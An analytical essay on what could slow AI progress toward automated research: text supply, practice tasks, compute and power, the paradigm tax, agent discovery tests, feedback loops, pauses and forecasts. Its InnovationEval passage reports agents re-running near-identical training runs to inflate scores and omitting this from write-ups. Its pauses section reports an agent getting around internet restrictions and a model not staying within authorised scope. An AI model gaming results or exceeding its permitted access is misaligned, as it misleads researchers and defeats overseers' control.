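*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. It puts the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, according to Silicon Canals. "Effective" means adjusted for quality and repetition. Epoch AI says that allowing for several passes over the same text raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. The paper forecasts that models will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends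 continue.

In 2024 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Semafor that the amount of data on the internet grew about 7% a year while the amount used for training grew 200%, which means it tripled. These figures give a rough date. Suppose the stock is S tokens, a developer's dataset is D tokens and grows by a factor of r each year, and a new method cuts the text needed by a factor of g. The text then lasts for

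t = (ln(S/D) + ln g) / ln(r/1.07) years

If a developer starts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 32 trillion tokens, triples its dataset each year and saves no data (g = 1), a stock of 300 trillion tokens lasts 2.2 years, until 2028. A stock of 100 trillion lasts 1.1 years, and a stock of 1,000 trillion lasts 3.3 years. A developer that already uses 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for frontier models, would exhaust the 300 trillion stock in less than five months.

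Open developers have added text more slowly than this since 2024. DeepSeek's dataset grew 2.2-fold between V3, at the end of 2024, and V4-Pro in 2026, which is closer to doubling each year. At that rate, the 300 trillion would last 3.6 years, until about 2030. The term ln g / ln(r/1.07) is the extra time that a saving adds.

| Cut in the text needed | Extra years if datasets triple each year | Extra years if datasets double each year |
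|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 5 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Even a tenfold improvement in data efficiency therefore gives developers only two to four more years. That improvement has to come from something other than repeated passes over the data, because the 300 trillion figure already includes their benefit.

If public text ran out, pretraining could continue through synthetic data, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and better data efficiency, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Their estimate of the available stock also leaves out images, video and private messages. But the easiest improvements would be gone. In their Dwarkesh Podcast article, Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed collection of web pages. They expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text adds little,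 though they have no particular reason to think it adds little. Forethought believes that the shortage of good text already held progress back in 2025, and that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it.

### Buying enough practice

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, which cost money. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Some people guess that data generation accounts for around 20% of compute, which would mean that each company also spends billions internally.

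A developer that spends $2 billion a year on practice tasks could buy between 1 million and 10 million of them at Epoch AI's reported prices of $200 to $2,000 each. The US government's classification has 867 detailed occupations, so an even split would give each one about 1,150 to 11,500 tasks. DeepSeek used nearly 25,000 tasks for software repair alone. Current budgets can therefore cover the most common jobs well or all jobs thinly. How much thin coverage matters depends on how well skill transfers from practised tasks to others.

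Cheaper environments would change this calculation, and DeepSeek's agents already build them for software. This seems to have gone less well for office work, where a language model suggested unrealistic tasks to the OSWorld 2.0 team. Sceptics argue that models don't understand messy workplaces well enough to generate the data that would teach them, which Transformer describes as a catch-22. Developers still hire people to produce this data. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, according to Forethought.

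There is no defensible estimate of when this limit will be reached, because developers don't publish how many occupations they have covered or how much each new environment improves a model. The date could also change quickly if agents learned to build realistic training environments, such as a simulated accounting department.

### Chips, power and money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI research are growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, but this mismatch is a fairly mild problem. Over four years, the largest run would become 256 to 625 times bigger at the old rate, and 119 times bigger at the rate of chip supply.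 At the slower rate, it would take only eight to 17 months longer to become 256 to 625 times bigger.

Keeping the supply of computing power growing 3.3-fold a year is much harder. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, a developer whose chips drew 1 gigawatt in 2026 would need about 31 gigawatts in 2030 to keep pace, roughly the average electricity demand of the United Kingdom. If computing power per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, as Byrnes assumed for nanochat, a developer that spent $30 billion on compute in 2026 would need to spend about $1.2 trillion in 2030.

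AI companies' revenue could cover this, since it has grown around threefold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold growth in spending that the calculation requires. But neither revenue nor spending can outgrow the rest of the economy for long, and Cunningham and colleagues list developers' possibly "run[ning] out of GDP" among the best arguments against acceleration. They also cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Growth in training compute seems likely to slow by around 2030, unless AI has made the economy grow much faster by then.

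Reinforcement learning may slow sooner, because part of its growth came from taking a larger share of the budget. At DeepSeek, reinforcement learning compute rose from 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero to more than 10% for V3.2 within a year. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2028, and after that it could grow faster than total compute only by taking chips from pretraining. This estimate is crude, since it uses two figures from one developer and the second includes other kinds of training. Some developers may already have reached that point. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining.

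Developers could also enlarge their final training runs by moving compute from other research. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Moving half of the rest to final runs would make them 5.5 times larger, or a little over a year of growth at the historical rate. OpenAI could do this only once, and it would have fewer experiments to guide its training decisions.

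### The paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling

Automated researchers could ease all these shortages by inventing methods that use data and compute better. Forethought expects this, but describes two ways a lack of data would slow the automated researchers themselves.

It calls one the paradigm tax. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. A technique that an AI system invents has no such literature. A human researcher could learn it from a single write-up, but a model that needs far more examples may understand it worse than it understands the Transformer. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the methods it invents. Progress slows whether the developer pays to generate a large and varied set of examples or avoids the new technique and loses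 its benefits.

The other is the human-quality ceiling. Developers have improved training data largely by drawing on what people already know, first by filtering web pages and then by hiring experts. This helps less as models approach the experts' level. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that test builders moved from undergraduates to doctoral students to leading specialists, and that even the specialists sometimes turn out to be slightly wrong. To go further, an AI system has to think for longer to produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, or build harder tasks than people have built. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it takes more compute than copying an expert.

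Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because both make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose the first major improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so the first three take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months. If every step takes 50% longer, those three take 18, 14.4 and 11.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the total time.

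The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a constant handicap. If the handicap grows by 50% at each step, the sequence becomes 18, 21.6 and 25.9 months, and progress slows down. In this example, progress speeds up only if the handicap grows by less than 25% per step.

The paradigm tax should disappear once a system can learn a new technique from one write-up. Forethought also notes that data in many areas is already close to the human ceiling, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, passing the ceiling probably has little effect.

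The work of preparing examples to teach new inventions could also grow. A later invention may build on several earlier ones that also lack a human literature, so each set of examples must cover more. Someone also has to test whether the examples teach correct ideas. For AI research, that means running experiments, which require compute, and in Forethought's scenario compute grows only slowly while software improves quickly.

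Compute is the bigger weakness in the claim, as Forethought partly admits. If many improvements work only in larger models, progress with a fixed amount of compute might be half as fast, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block" an acceleration. Forethought classes this as a compute problem, so its conclusion about data still holds, but forecasts of AI progress have to account for both.

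Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A and T both at 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms. The real relationship is surely less strict, but Gundlach and colleagues' results on the Transformer point in this direction.

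A similar limit applies if AI systems can improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training must run two processes that each use half the compute, and agents cut the compute needed for one of them by a factor of ten. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even if that process needed no compute, the improvement would be only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when the part AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

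### Agents try to make a discovery

Automated research can start only if agents can find new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of this ability. Agents had to invent a post-training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

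Neither method came close to SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. At equal running time, the part of Sol's method that followed the rules achieved 15%, and it seemed to be based on older techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. On average, the best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical run, so a useless method can easily look good. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs. A researcher would have had to check all of the agents' work before using any of it.

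Knowing about SDPO helped agents less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably memorised details of the paper, got the highest score with a partial copy of the method but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The paradigm tax predicts this result for a technique with hardly any literature, but we would also see it if agents were bad at long experiments. Giving them the same task with an older, well-documented method would help separate the two explanations.

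InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. But a different kind of test had a similar result. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Both attempts used less than half of their budget for model use. The reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the logs support many of their complaints.

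However, agents may not need to invent a new paradigm to speed up progress. Patel and Han relay AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in pretraining data came from experiments an automated researcher could run, such as training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their scores. If better data produced most of the gains, as the data view holds, then much of the work behind them is measurable and repetitive, which is the kind agents already do well. So the data view doesn't imply slow progress once agents can run the experiments.

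### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Capability points are measured on Epoch AI's capability index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is about ln 3/ln 3 = 1. The third is about 6.5, because multiplying compute or efficiency by 2.72 raises the index by about 6.5 points. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

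They then estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models improved by 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) = 1.09, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, well short of the required 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

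This conclusion depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. With Ho's best guess of ten times, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be worth only 4% per point. Because research also needs chips, the gain in research as a whole is smaller than the gain in people's productivity. The loop is probably too weak to sustain itself at present, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

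Better measurements are scarce. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research have no human results for comparison, or have them only for eight or 40 hours of work. In a pilot experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This speed-up would meet the 15% threshold only if Fable 5 were no more than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the index. The estimate also comes from a single task with an easily measured result.

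The laboratories' own figures point to much greater use of AI but are hard to translate into progress. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the increase could reflect more research or just longer programs. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that figure doesn't measure what the agents produced. Outsiders can't check most of these figures. METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

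METR concluded in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

### Pauses and government limits

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

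The visible delay to OpenAI's releases was a month or two, far less than a shortage of chips or practice tasks could cause. Governments can also delay releases. Buntz reports that in June a US export-control directive was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from the public. Longer pauses would matter more, especially if several developers paused together, because one that pauses alone risks losing its lead.

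### Forecasts to 2030

Few forecasters say which of these limits they take into account, so the last column below is partly inferred from what would have to happen for each forecast to come true.

| Source | Forecast | Limits it sets aside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's extrapolation | Models reliably complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 | Slower growth in compute and a shortage of long practice tasks |
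| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Weak research judgement and further long pauses |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of a system that could build its own successor unaided | Missing data on research skills and the paradigm tax |
| METR's survey, August 2025 | By 2029, a 20% chance (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) that effective compute grows three times as fast | None in particular; the low odds leave room for all of them |
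| Forethought | AI learns most work in competitive industries within a year of a burst of software progress; no date | A compute shortage that could prevent the burst |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Models use all public human text between 2026 and 2032 | Chips, power and money, since datasets have to keep growing |

Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. METR's forecasters answered before agents improved greatly in early 2026, so they might well give higher odds now. But Clark's 60% is consistent with their low figures, because a system capable of building its successor might still have to wait months for the chips to train it.
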